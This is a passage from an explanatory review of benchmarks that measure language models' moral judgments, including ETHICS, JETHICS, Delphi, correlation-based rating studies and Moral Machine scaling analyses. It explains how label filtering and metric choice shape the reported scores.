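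Another 18% of the deontology items could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible, so they didn't test ethics. A larger model could score higher on those by knowing more about the world. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object to the domain names. The deontology items test whether a model can apply a rule, but a utilitarian can also endorse rules if they have good consequences. A high score on "deontology" therefore doesn't mean that a model reasons like a deontologist.

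### What the filter lets through

A rule that keeps only scenarios on which at least four of five annotators agree still lets through many contested ones. If the public divides 60 to 40 on a scenario, five random annotators will meet this threshold 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they will agree on the less popular verdict. The rule keeps 92% of scenarios on which the public divides 90 to 10.

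Consider a hypothetical pool in which people are unanimous on half the scenarios and divided 60 to 40 on the rest. Without a filter, an ideal judge would match the majority of five annotators 84% of the time. With the filter, the divided scenarios make up only 30% of the pool, and the ideal judge matches 94% of the labels. The filter raises the accuracy ceiling by ten points without improving anyone's judgment. The 95% rule for the long Reddit posts is much stricter and removes nearly every 60–40 case.

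Scores then cluster near the top. On commonsense, Machidon and colleagues found the 12-billion-parameter Gemma within three points of every proprietary model. The test contains few cases that would separate a better moral judge from a worse one, so the narrow gap does not show that the small model is nearly as good a judge as the large ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out contested cases, telling scenario writers to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing. They separately collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split roughly evenly, and tested whether their networks were less confident about these posts than about clear ones. The three networks were 85% to 90% accurate on clear cases. Their confidence distinguished clear from unclear cases poorly, scoring 58%, 69% and 56% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

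*Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that the design choices behind ETHICS are mostly in appendices, where readers easily overlook them. This criticism is fair for the relabelling rules, but the main text of the ETHICS paper states plainly that the scenarios are not dilemmas. People who cite an ETHICS score often leave this out.

### A Japanese counterpart

Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a Japanese dataset of 77,896 items, by the same method. Workers wrote and labelled each item, three or four others checked whether the label fitted, and the team excluded items with split verdicts. The table gives the checkers' agreement (kappa) and the scores, in percent, of two pairs of models. The llm-jp models are Japanese and differ mainly in size. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the GPT-4o models, but the mini version is presumably smaller.

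| Domain | Kappa | llm-jp 3.7B | llm-jp 13B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.74 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| Justice (desert) | 0.61 | 29.2 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 72.8 |
| Justice (impartiality) | 0.78 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 62.4 | 53.2 |
| Deontology (requests) | 0.61 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 53.2 |
| Deontology (roles) | 0.78 | 33.6 | 69.2 | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.18 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
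| Virtue | 0.59 | 19.0 | 36.0 | 14.5 | 44.5 |
| Overall | 0.61 | 32.6 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 71.3 |

The larger llm-jp model scored higher in every row and 17 points higher on average. This is cleaner evidence for an effect of size than most, since one group built both models for the same purpose. However, the all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap. On claims about what people deserve, the 17.6-point difference corresponds to about nine points per item if errors are independent. On commonsense, where each item is scored separately, the gain was under seven points. Takeshita and Rzepka also compared Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters with a version of the same size that had extra training in Japanese, which scored 11 points higher on average.

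GPT-4o's 93.4% on utilitarianism is surprisingly high for labels with a kappa of 0.18. If the two answers were equally common, that kappa would mean that two checkers agreed only 59% of the time. If all items were also equally hard, an ideal judge would match the majority of three checkers about 80% of the time. One explanation is that the dataset excludes split items. If it kept only unanimous ones, the ideal judge would reach about 94%. The other is that most checkers simply approved the proposed label, which lowers kappa even when people rarely disagree. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low kappa to differences in personal ideas of well-being and argue that the exclusions protect label quality. Even so, the score covers only the well-being comparisons that were kept, which may be a small and easy part of the subject.

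Some of GPT-4o's remaining errors come from local norms. It rated singing a children's cartoon theme song at the end of a tearful graduation as acceptable, but Japanese annotators did not. Other errors look like misreadings, such as when it judged it wrong to go shopping in midsummer without leaving a child in the car.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on a much larger set of people's moral judgments. This dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgments from existing collections, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. Delphi started as an 11-billion-parameter network already trained on commonsense questions. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong.

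On held-out Norm Bank items, Delphi matched the label 92.8% of the time and GPT-3 60.2%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models need explicit moral teaching because they do not learn enough from web text. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4, so there was almost no gain between those two models on this test.

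Other figures in the same article suggest that much of Delphi's lead came from learning what the labels look like. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt contained worked examples, which put it above GPT-4 without them. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. So few examples probably showed it how annotators apply words such as "rude" and "okay" to actions it could already interpret, rather than teaching it morality from scratch. Delphi needed the full dataset to gain the last six percentage points. Size also mattered, since the 11-billion-parameter network was a better starting point than a smaller one from the same family.

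The public demonstration of Delphi drew ridicule as soon as it opened. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful, and that visitors easily got racist and sexist verdicts from it. Its makers added a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, called any model trained to give moral verdicts "unsafe at any accuracy". They objected that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgments with medical advice and religious rules, so that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy comes out as "bad", and that its short snippets lack the context people use when they judge. Their main objection was that even a model with the best possible score could only reproduce the verdicts of the people polled,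 who were mostly white Americans, at the time of the poll. They held that an average of opinions can't replace the debate through which a society revises its morals, and that a machine that issues verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intend.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) extends the complaint to every ethics benchmark, arguing that a benchmark needs a true answer and that researchers assume one exists. It proposes talking about values and stating whose they are. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had moved some way towards this, describing Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgments and acknowledging its biases and limited cultural awareness. For such a predictor, 92.8% is a good result. The 2021 conclusion that models must be taught morality is harder to defend, because it treats a failure to predict these annotators as a lack of moral sense.

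### Labels without annotators

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested the 2021 conclusion directly. They asked whether untuned base models could label moral scenarios with no human labels to learn from. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), is a search for the set of labels that hangs together best according to the model itself. It gives each candidate set a score:

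$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled items}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

Here $x_i$ is a scenario, $y_i$ its provisional label ("true" or "false" for a claim such as "what I did was clearly wrong"), and $\alpha$ a weight. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A. The search starts from a few random labels, proposes a label for one item at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck early.

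The resulting labels matched the human ones on at least 81% of about 2,000 Norm Bank items for all four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B). When asked directly, the base version of Llama 8B did barely better than chance, and the 70B one reached about 75%.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the same comparison on four ETHICS domains, with 1,024 items in each. On commonsense, the method raised the small Llama's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral's from 67% to 96%. On deontology and justice, the small Llama's accuracy rose from about 58% to 80%, and the large one's from under 80% to 94%. Accuracy stayed lowest on utilitarianism, at 60% for the small Llama and Mistral and 82% for the large Llama, which fits the doubts about that domain's labels. Across the four domains, the large Llama beat the small one by about 12 points, but OLMo 2 did about as well as the large Llama with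 less than a fifth of its parameters. Models fine-tuned on these self-made labels did about as well on most tasks as models fine-tuned on human labels.

These results are strong evidence that models can agree with annotators without being given their verdicts. Much of the agreement is available after pretraining, and both fine-tuning on labels and ICM seem mostly to bring it out. The results are weaker evidence that models reach moral conclusions independently of people, because ICM removes the annotators but the pretraining text still contains millions of writers who share their outlook. ICM also looks for whichever concept best organises the items, and it succeeds only if the model already represents that concept clearly. The concept it found was close to the annotators' idea of wrongness, which suggests that this idea is common in writing but does not show that it is correct.

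Contamination is also possible, because ETHICS and its labels have been on the web since 2020. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters and no access to the labels during the search, matched the original commonsense labels 96% of the time. Panels of ten people in India, voting together, matched them 93.9% of the time, although the samples differ. Training on a lot of American text would explain Mistral's higher agreement, and so would a copy of the dataset in the pretraining data.

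## Correlation with people's average moral ratings

A label such as "wrong" puts lying and murder in the same class, though most people think murder is far worse. To capture such differences, psychologists ask people to rate acts on a numerical scale and average the answers. Researchers then have a language model rate the same acts and usually report the correlation between its ratings and people's averages. A GPT-3.5 model had reached a correlation of 0.95 by 2023, which left newer models little room to score higher. A model can reach a correlation this high even when its ratings differ greatly from people's.

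### 464 scenarios and one model

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, had text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, rate 464 short scenarios from five published papers on a scale from -4 (as unethical as possible) to 4 (as ethical as possible). The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. According to Vaiano's *A ética segundo ChatGPT*, the researchers first showed the model 16 other scenarios with people's average ratings. These examples probably helped by showing the model how people use the scale.

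The correlation of 0.95 is for all 464 scenarios. In the one source dataset that could be broken down by gender and age, it stayed above 0.93 for each group. The team also checked that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

Dillion and colleagues call the result "just one anecdote" and suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict, because they depend so much on a few obvious features, such as whether someone acted on purpose and whether there was a vulnerable victim. They recommend using models to try out hypotheses, pilot survey questions and double-check findings from human data. They don't recommend replacing people for now, partly because a model tends to give a single typical opinion, whereas a sample of people would give many.

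To replace human participants, a model would have to reproduce their actual ratings. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) instead studied whether people like the moral evaluations that GPT-4 writes.

### Perfect correlation without agreement

Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are -2, -1, 1 and 2, and a model rates the same acts -4, -2, 2 and 4. The correlation is

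$$r = \frac{s_{hm}}{s_h\, s_m}$$

where $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and model ratings across the acts, and $s_{hm}$ is their covariance. Here $s_h^2 = 2.5$, $s_m^2 = 10$ and $s_{hm} = 5$, so $r = 5/\sqrt{25} = 1$. But the model's ratings are 1.5 points away from people's on average. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes any difference in how widely the ratings spread, so a model can double or halve every rating without changing $r$.

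Other measures do register the difference. The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap in points. The spread ratio, $s_m/s_h$, is above 1 for a model whose ratings are too extreme and below 1 for one whose ratings are too compressed. The concordance correlation combines everything in one number:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the two average ratings. It equals 1 only if every rating matches. The table compares four hypothetical models with the human ratings above.

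| Model's ratings | Correlation | Mean absolute difference | Spread ratio | Concordance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4, -2, 2, 4 (doubled) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| -1, -0.5, 0.5, 1 (halved) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| -1, 0, 2, 3 (one point too high) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| -2, 1, -1, 2 (middle acts swapped) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The concordance correlation is the same for the doubled and the halved ratings, so you need the spread ratio to tell extreme ratings from compressed ones. The last two models have the same mean absolute difference, but only the model that swapped the middle acts gets their order wrong. Someone with a few human ratings could correct the other three models with a simple formula. Correlation is therefore a reasonable measure if you only care about how a model orders acts by severity, but a poor one if you want to use its ratings as they stand.

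### Extreme and clumped ratings

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and his colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in a *Scientific Reports* paper. They compared ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations by text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o with ratings by 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. This resembles the doubled ratings in the table, except that neutral acts also shifted upwards.

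This kind of error matters wherever someone applies a cutoff. A moderator who used a model with extreme ratings to remove every post describing an act rated below -3 would remove many posts about acts that people rate at -2.

The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one used nine and the other 16, while people's averages took 57 different values. This is partly because the models' ratings are single answers. One person answering in whole numbers from -4 to 4 can also use only nine values, while an average over many people can fall between whole numbers. Rounding also lowers the correlation very little. If people's averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, rounding each average to a whole number would give ratings that still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the original averages.

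Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because it would give the same score only to acts within a point of each other. Ohio State University reports that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

The count of 52 is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of raters. With enough raters, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more than how many there are.

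### Why the correlation saturates

Dillion's scenarios range from serious wrongs to saving a life, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Suppose half the scenarios are good acts with ratings centred on 2, half are bad acts with ratings centred on -2, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 1. A model that only sorted acts into good and bad, and gave every act in a group the same rating, would have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89. Correctly rating how good or bad each act is within its group could raise the correlation only from 0.89 to 1.

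The same thing happens if a model makes small random errors. If these have a standard deviation of $e$ and are unrelated to people's ratings, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s_h}{\sqrt{s_h^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $s_h = 2$, a later model that halved the error from 0.6 to 0.3 points would raise the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.99, so the improvement would look negligible.

The improvement would be much easier to see among scenarios of similar severity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) groups its vignettes into such blocks. In the first block, people's average ratings of wrongness run only from 2.8, for a US ambassador who jokes in Great Britain about how stupid Americans are, to 3.7, for a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The block's seven ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the same halving of the error, from 0.6 to 0.3 points, would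 raise the expected correlation from 0.41 to 0.66.

Noise in the human averages also matters more when the range is narrow. If 30 people rated each vignette and their individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the averages would have a standard error of 0.18, and even a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of only about 0.73 in this block. Seven items are far too few for a stable correlation. A test of this kind needs many blocks and many raters, which may be why researchers more often use a wide range of scenarios.

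### Several models on the same scenarios

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 72 of the original scenarios, using new ratings from 727 people matched to the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The paper also includes 72 versions reworded to change their meaning, which the table below leaves out. The third column gives the mean squared difference between the model's rating and people's average rating. The last column gives its square root, which is a typical error in points on the scale from -4 to 4.

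| Model | Correlation | Mean squared difference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The correlations are practically identical, and with 72 scenarios the margin of error on 0.97 runs from about 0.95 to 0.98. But the mean squared difference is three times as large for GPT-3.5 as for Qwen3. Most of that gap must come from how the models use the rating scale. Rescaling each model's ratings with the best straight-line formula would reduce its mean squared difference to $(1 - r^2)s_h^2$, where $s_h$ is the standard deviation of people's average ratings. For $s_h = 2$, this is about 0.24 for three of the models and 0.16 for GPT-5. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the ratings moved closer to people's numbers but got hardly any measurably better at predicting which acts people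 consider worse.

Larger models don't consistently make smaller errors either. Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, came closest to people's ratings, ahead of GPT-5, which is almost certainly much larger. The two models come from different developers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

Dillion and colleagues are right to caution in the 2026 paper that a statistically clear gap need not be meaningful. They point out that two random halves of their human sample also differed, by 0.23 points on average. But if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, that average corresponds to a typical error of about 0.29, as the table defines it. The models' errors are 2.5 to 4 times as large, so human disagreement is not what limits these scores. With human averages this precise, a perfect predictor would have a correlation above 0.99 and a typical error of about 0.14.

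The wording of the request may explain some of the error. The models were asked how ethical an act was, not how people would rate it, so an extreme answer is not necessarily a bad prediction. The team also tried to recover the whole spread of human answers. They measured how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move along the rating scale to match people's. This distance was 1.10 points when they asked GPT-5 for its own rating 500 times, and 0.61 when they asked it what share of people would choose each rating. GPT-3.5 did worse when asked for shares (1.61) than when asked repeatedly for its own rating (1.43), but improved to 0.72 when asked for the average and standard deviation of people's ratings.

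In another test from the same paper, correlations were well below 1. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B predicted average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles, pooled across 32 countries. GPT-4.1 had the higher correlation, 0.68 against 0.52, but Llama had the slightly smaller mean squared difference, 0.23 against 0.25. The reported slopes and errors imply that people's averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.48 across the questions. Giving the overall average as the answer to every question would therefore have produced a mean squared difference of about 0.23, no worse than either model's. So a small error can be as misleading as a high correlation, and it has to be compared with how much the human averages vary.

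### Larger models and the loyalty gap

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, the study mentioned earlier in which larger models were further from people, also used ratings. It had 21 models from six developers rate 116 vignettes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The vignettes describe moral violations (of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) and breaches of mere social convention. The models ranked the kinds of violation roughly as a representative sample of Americans had. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely.

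A gap like this hardly affects a correlation. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a model matches them exactly, except that it rates one vignette in seven half a point too low. If those vignettes are otherwise typical, the correlation is still about 0.985. That figure alone would not reveal that the model consistently rates one kind of wrong as less serious than people do.

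The evidence that the gap grows with size is weaker. For most developers, the newer and more capable models were further from people on a plot that reduces the scores for all the concerns to two dimensions, which makes distances only approximate. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of generation. The study includes two published sizes for only one release, Llama 3.1 (70 and 405 billion parameters), and Meta's models were among the closest to people.

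The finding about loyalty is more convincing, because an earlier model showed something similar. Dillion and colleagues (2023) noted that people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not, and that GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. In both cases, people seem to have given more weight to loyalty to one's own side. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models struggle when moral intuitions compete. If so, more capable models should come closer to people on loyalty. The later study hypothesizes instead that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. This explanation gives no reason to expect more capable models to come closer, and it fits better with the later study's finding that OpenAI's models, most of them newer than GPT-3.5, gave loyalty violations particularly low ratings.

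## Moral Machine dilemmas across 75 models

A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's even when every rating is twice as extreme. Studies that use the Moral Machine measure agreement in a way that penalises this exaggeration.

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at MIT and their colleagues opened in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it should kill. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million such choices by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

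A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features of the groups, with two dilemmas for each feature: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or elderly, fit or large, higher or lower social status, and women or men. Each dilemma also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas. The remaining dilemma in each session is completely random.

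*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) presented the dilemmas as text to four models. The Moral Machine website had asked people what the car should do and showed them pictures, with an optional written description. Takemoto instead asked the models which case was "better for autonomous driving" and described some pedestrians as "flouting the law", which might influence a model more than a picture of a red light influences a person.

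### Computing one AMCE

The AMCE of a feature is the difference between two probabilities. For age,

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly}),$$

averaged over the other features. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas that set young people against elderly ones:

| Crossing signals | Dilemmas | Young spared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 80% |
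| Young on green, elderly on red | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Young on red, elderly on green | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The model spares the young in 74 of the 100 dilemmas. But dilemmas without signals are more common only because of the experiment's design, so Awad and colleagues weight each legal situation equally. The young then survive in $(80 + 100 + 30)/3 = 70\%$ of cases and the elderly in the other 30%, so the AMCE is $0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$.

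One of the two groups always survives, so an AMCE is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the weighted share of choices that favour one side. People's AMCE for age is 0.49, which means they spared the young about three times in four. Their AMCE for letting the car stay on course is 0.06, which means they chose inaction only 53% of the time.

The AMCEs for some features are calculated from a narrower set of dilemmas. Passengers can't jaywalk, for example, so the AMCE for obeying the law only compares pedestrians crossing on green with pedestrians crossing on red. The values also depend on the mix of dilemmas. Awad and colleagues estimate that including dilemmas between two similar groups, such as men against men, would have halved the AMCEs for five of the features. Takemoto generated his dilemmas by the same method, so the models' AMCEs are comparable with people's.

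### What a distance means

Takemoto combines the nine differences between a model's AMCEs ($m_i$) and people's ($h_i$) into one distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

A model that is off by 0.1 on every feature has a $D$ of 0.3, and so does a model that is off by 0.3 on one feature and exactly right on the others.

These numbers mean little without reference points, which Takemoto doesn't provide. Readers can calculate some from the human AMCEs in Awad and colleagues' chart, which range from about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets to 0.06 for inaction.

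| Hypothetical way of choosing | Approximate $D$ |
|---|---|
| Always let the car go straight on | 1.4 |
| Flip a coin | 1.1 |
| Always spare humans, larger groups and the young, and otherwise flip a coin | 1.0 |
| Share all of people's preferences, but 60% more strongly | 0.6 |

The strategy in the third row always follows the three strongest public preferences, yet it scores barely better on $D$ than a coin flip, because a model scores well on $D$ when it divides its choices the way people divide theirs. If 80% of people would spare the human in every dilemma between humans and pets, a model that always spares the human matches the majority every time, but its AMCE is 1, while people's is 0.6. A judge with the best possible score against majority labels would therefore do badly on $D$. Making a model more decisive can improve its agreement with the majority and worsen its score on $D$.

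### Preferences stronger than people's

GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and those who obey the law over those who break it. Its average marginal component effect (AMCE) for sparing humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people, which means it chose the humans about 95% of the time and people chose them about 80% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 all favoured pedestrians and women more than people did. Even so, the two GPT models were the closest to people of the four models that Takemoto tested in 2023.

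Takemoto suggests that models are so uncompromising because training rewards confident predictions. In addition, human AMCEs are moderate partly because they pool the choices of millions of people, many of whom disagree. A single person with firm views might have a more extreme profile than GPT-4.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) fits this explanation. Its experiments used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, while models answered Moral Machine dilemmas. This made the models less certain overall and brought their answers significantly closer to people's. Most of the added uncertainty came from greater disagreement among the thinned-out networks that dropout produces, while the average uncertainty of the individual networks hardly changed.

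This is weak evidence of better moral judgment, though. If a model's preferences are too strong, any change that pulls them towards zero reduces $D$ at first, even if the model is just ignoring the dilemma more often.

### Size and distance

Takemoto and a colleague then ran the experiment on 52 models. Among the open models, whose parameter counts are public, size had a correlation of -0.54 with distance from human judgments, so larger models tended to be closer to people. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than the ones they replaced.

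In 2026, Takemoto extended the comparison to 75 configurations. Standard models judged 10,000 dilemmas and models in reasoning mode judged the first 5,000, because they take longer to answer. The rank correlation between size and distance was -0.73, and the best-fitting curve was a power law,

$$D \propto S^{-0.10},$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters and the exponent has a standard error of 0.01.

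The exponent is small, so ten times as many parameters multiply $D$ by $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$, a reduction of about 21%. Halving $D$ takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many parameters. The 95% range for this multiple runs from about 300 to 6,000, because a small change in such a small exponent changes it a lot.

In Takemoto's regression, the typical $D$ is about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion. By the reference points above, the typical small model is about as far from people as a rule that always sends the car straight on, and further away than a coin flip. The typical $D$ falls below that of a coin flip somewhere between 10 and 20 billion parameters, so much of the improvement with size is from worse than chance up to chance level. A $D$ of 0.7 is still considerable, equivalent to an error of 0.23 on every feature.

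Small models could do worse than chance because they misread the dilemmas, not because they have strange values. PaLM 2, the model furthest from people in the 2023 study, slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often answered that fewer people would die, and it gave the same explanation when the groups were the same size. To get a low $D$, a model has to keep track of who dies in which case, and larger models are probably better at this regardless of their values.

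The fitted curve relating $D$ to model size accounts for half the variation in the logarithm of $D$ ($R^2 = 0.50$). The typical gap between a model and the curve is about as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in size. If those gaps are roughly normally distributed, a model ten times larger than another will be closer to human judgments about three times in four.

### How much the curve can support

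The data don't clearly favour a power law over other slow declines, although Takemoto calls the relationship a "universal power-law". The power law has an $R^2$ of 0.50. A logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces $D$ by the same amount instead of the same percentage, has an $R^2$ of 0.47. The two values are only roughly comparable, because the first measures fit to the logarithm of $D$ and the second measures fit to $D$ itself.

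The choice of curve hardly matters within the tested range, but it matters a great deal for predictions beyond it. A logarithmic curve through 1.4 at 1 billion parameters and 0.7 at 1 trillion would reach zero at about 1 quadrillion. The power law still gives about 0.35 at that size, though neither figure is very reliable.

The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outsiders' estimates. Random errors in these estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. But if the estimators inferred size partly from how capable a model seemed, the errors would make the relationship look stronger. The correlation of -0.54 among open models avoids this problem. It is weaker than the -0.73 for all 75 configurations, although the two sets of models differ in other ways too.

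Even an official parameter count can be ambiguous. Some large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token. Ranking models by active parameters could give quite a different order than ranking them by total size.

Release date had no significant effect once Takemoto had accounted for size ($p = 0.76$). He warns that 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for gradual improvements to become visible. His estimate is compatible with a yearly change in $D$ of between an 8% reduction and a 14% increase, so a large yearly improvement independent of size is unlikely for this period. We can't tell from this result whether the change from the models of 2020 to those of 2024 was due more to size or to better training.

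Larger models also tend to have more training data and computing power. Takemoto compared models within families to reduce this problem, and the trend was mostly downwards there too, but each family contributed only 8 to 19 models. He notes that isolating the effect of size would take controlled experiments that are impractical at this scale.

He also argues that memorisation can't explain the trend, because his generated dilemmas are unlikely to appear word for word in any training data. This is convincing for individual dilemmas, but a model could still have learned that people prefer to save children, since the Moral Machine results have been public since 2018 and the press covered them widely. Larger models may have memorised those results better.

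### A human yardstick for distance

The Moral Machine's human profile contains almost no noise because it is based on millions of votes. The standard error of people's AMCE for age is 0.0008, and a model that divided its choices exactly as people did would have a distance $D$ of almost zero. It is unclear, however, how large a given distance is by human standards.

In a survey completed by 492,921 Moral Machine visitors, Awad and colleagues report that differences in age, gender, education, income, politics and religion each changed every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by less than 0.1. Across the nine AMCEs, men and women with otherwise similar backgrounds are therefore less than 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance, while the typical model with 1 trillion parameters is 0.7 from the average of all visitors.

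Countries would be a better comparison because they differ more. Awad and colleagues calculated profiles for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where the preference for sparing humans over pets was also weaker than in the other two. If the typical country were about 0.7 from the global average, the largest models would be no more unusual than that country, but if it were 0.2 away, they would be clear outliers.

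The published analysis doesn't settle this because Awad and colleagues standardised each AMCE before measuring distances between countries, so a feature on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ widely. Those distances are not on the same scale as $D$. Researchers could recalculate them from the raw country AMCEs, but they would have to allow for sampling error. A country with 100 respondents who each completed one session has only about 200 dilemmas for each of the six group features, and sampling error alone would put its estimated profile roughly 0.2 away from its true one.

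Country profiles would also show whether larger models are moving towards the judgments of people in general or those of one region. Takemoto notes that most participants were from Western countries and that the trend might differ in other regions. The participants were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues think their sample is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers against treating it as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

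Bigman and Gray (2020) raise a more basic objection to the human profile in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that people appear to want cars to value some lives above others only because the Moral Machine forces them to choose between two groups. When they changed the task, this apparent preference did not hold up.

Some official guidance also conflicts with the human profile. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. A model that followed this rule and matched people perfectly on everything else would have a $D$ of at least 0.49 because of age alone, and about 0.6 once status, fitness and gender are included. That is only slightly closer to people than the typical model with 1,000 billion parameters. A low $D$ and fair treatment therefore partly conflict, since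 a model could reduce its distance by learning to prefer executives to homeless people.

### Reasoning mode

Takemoto found that reasoning models were about 16% closer to people than other models of the same size and release date. The advantage shrank with size, and his coefficients imply the following:

| Parameters | Reduction in $D$ with reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% |
| 10 billion | 20% |
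| 100 billion | 9% |
| about 550 billion | none |

Takemoto's explanation is that very large models already have much of what extended reasoning adds. This fits the idea that small models misread the dilemmas, since writing out the deaths in each case should help a model that would otherwise lose track of them. It would help much less if the model read the dilemma correctly but had different preferences from humans.

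The evidence for the shrinking advantage is modest ($p = 0.024$). The statistical model also estimates a perfect correlation between each family's starting level and its slope, which usually means there are too few data to estimate the two separately. Takemoto's reasoning category also mixes models trained specifically to reason with models whose thinking mode users can turn on and off. A gap between a specialised reasoning model and an ordinary one could come from the extra training rather than the reasoning itself.

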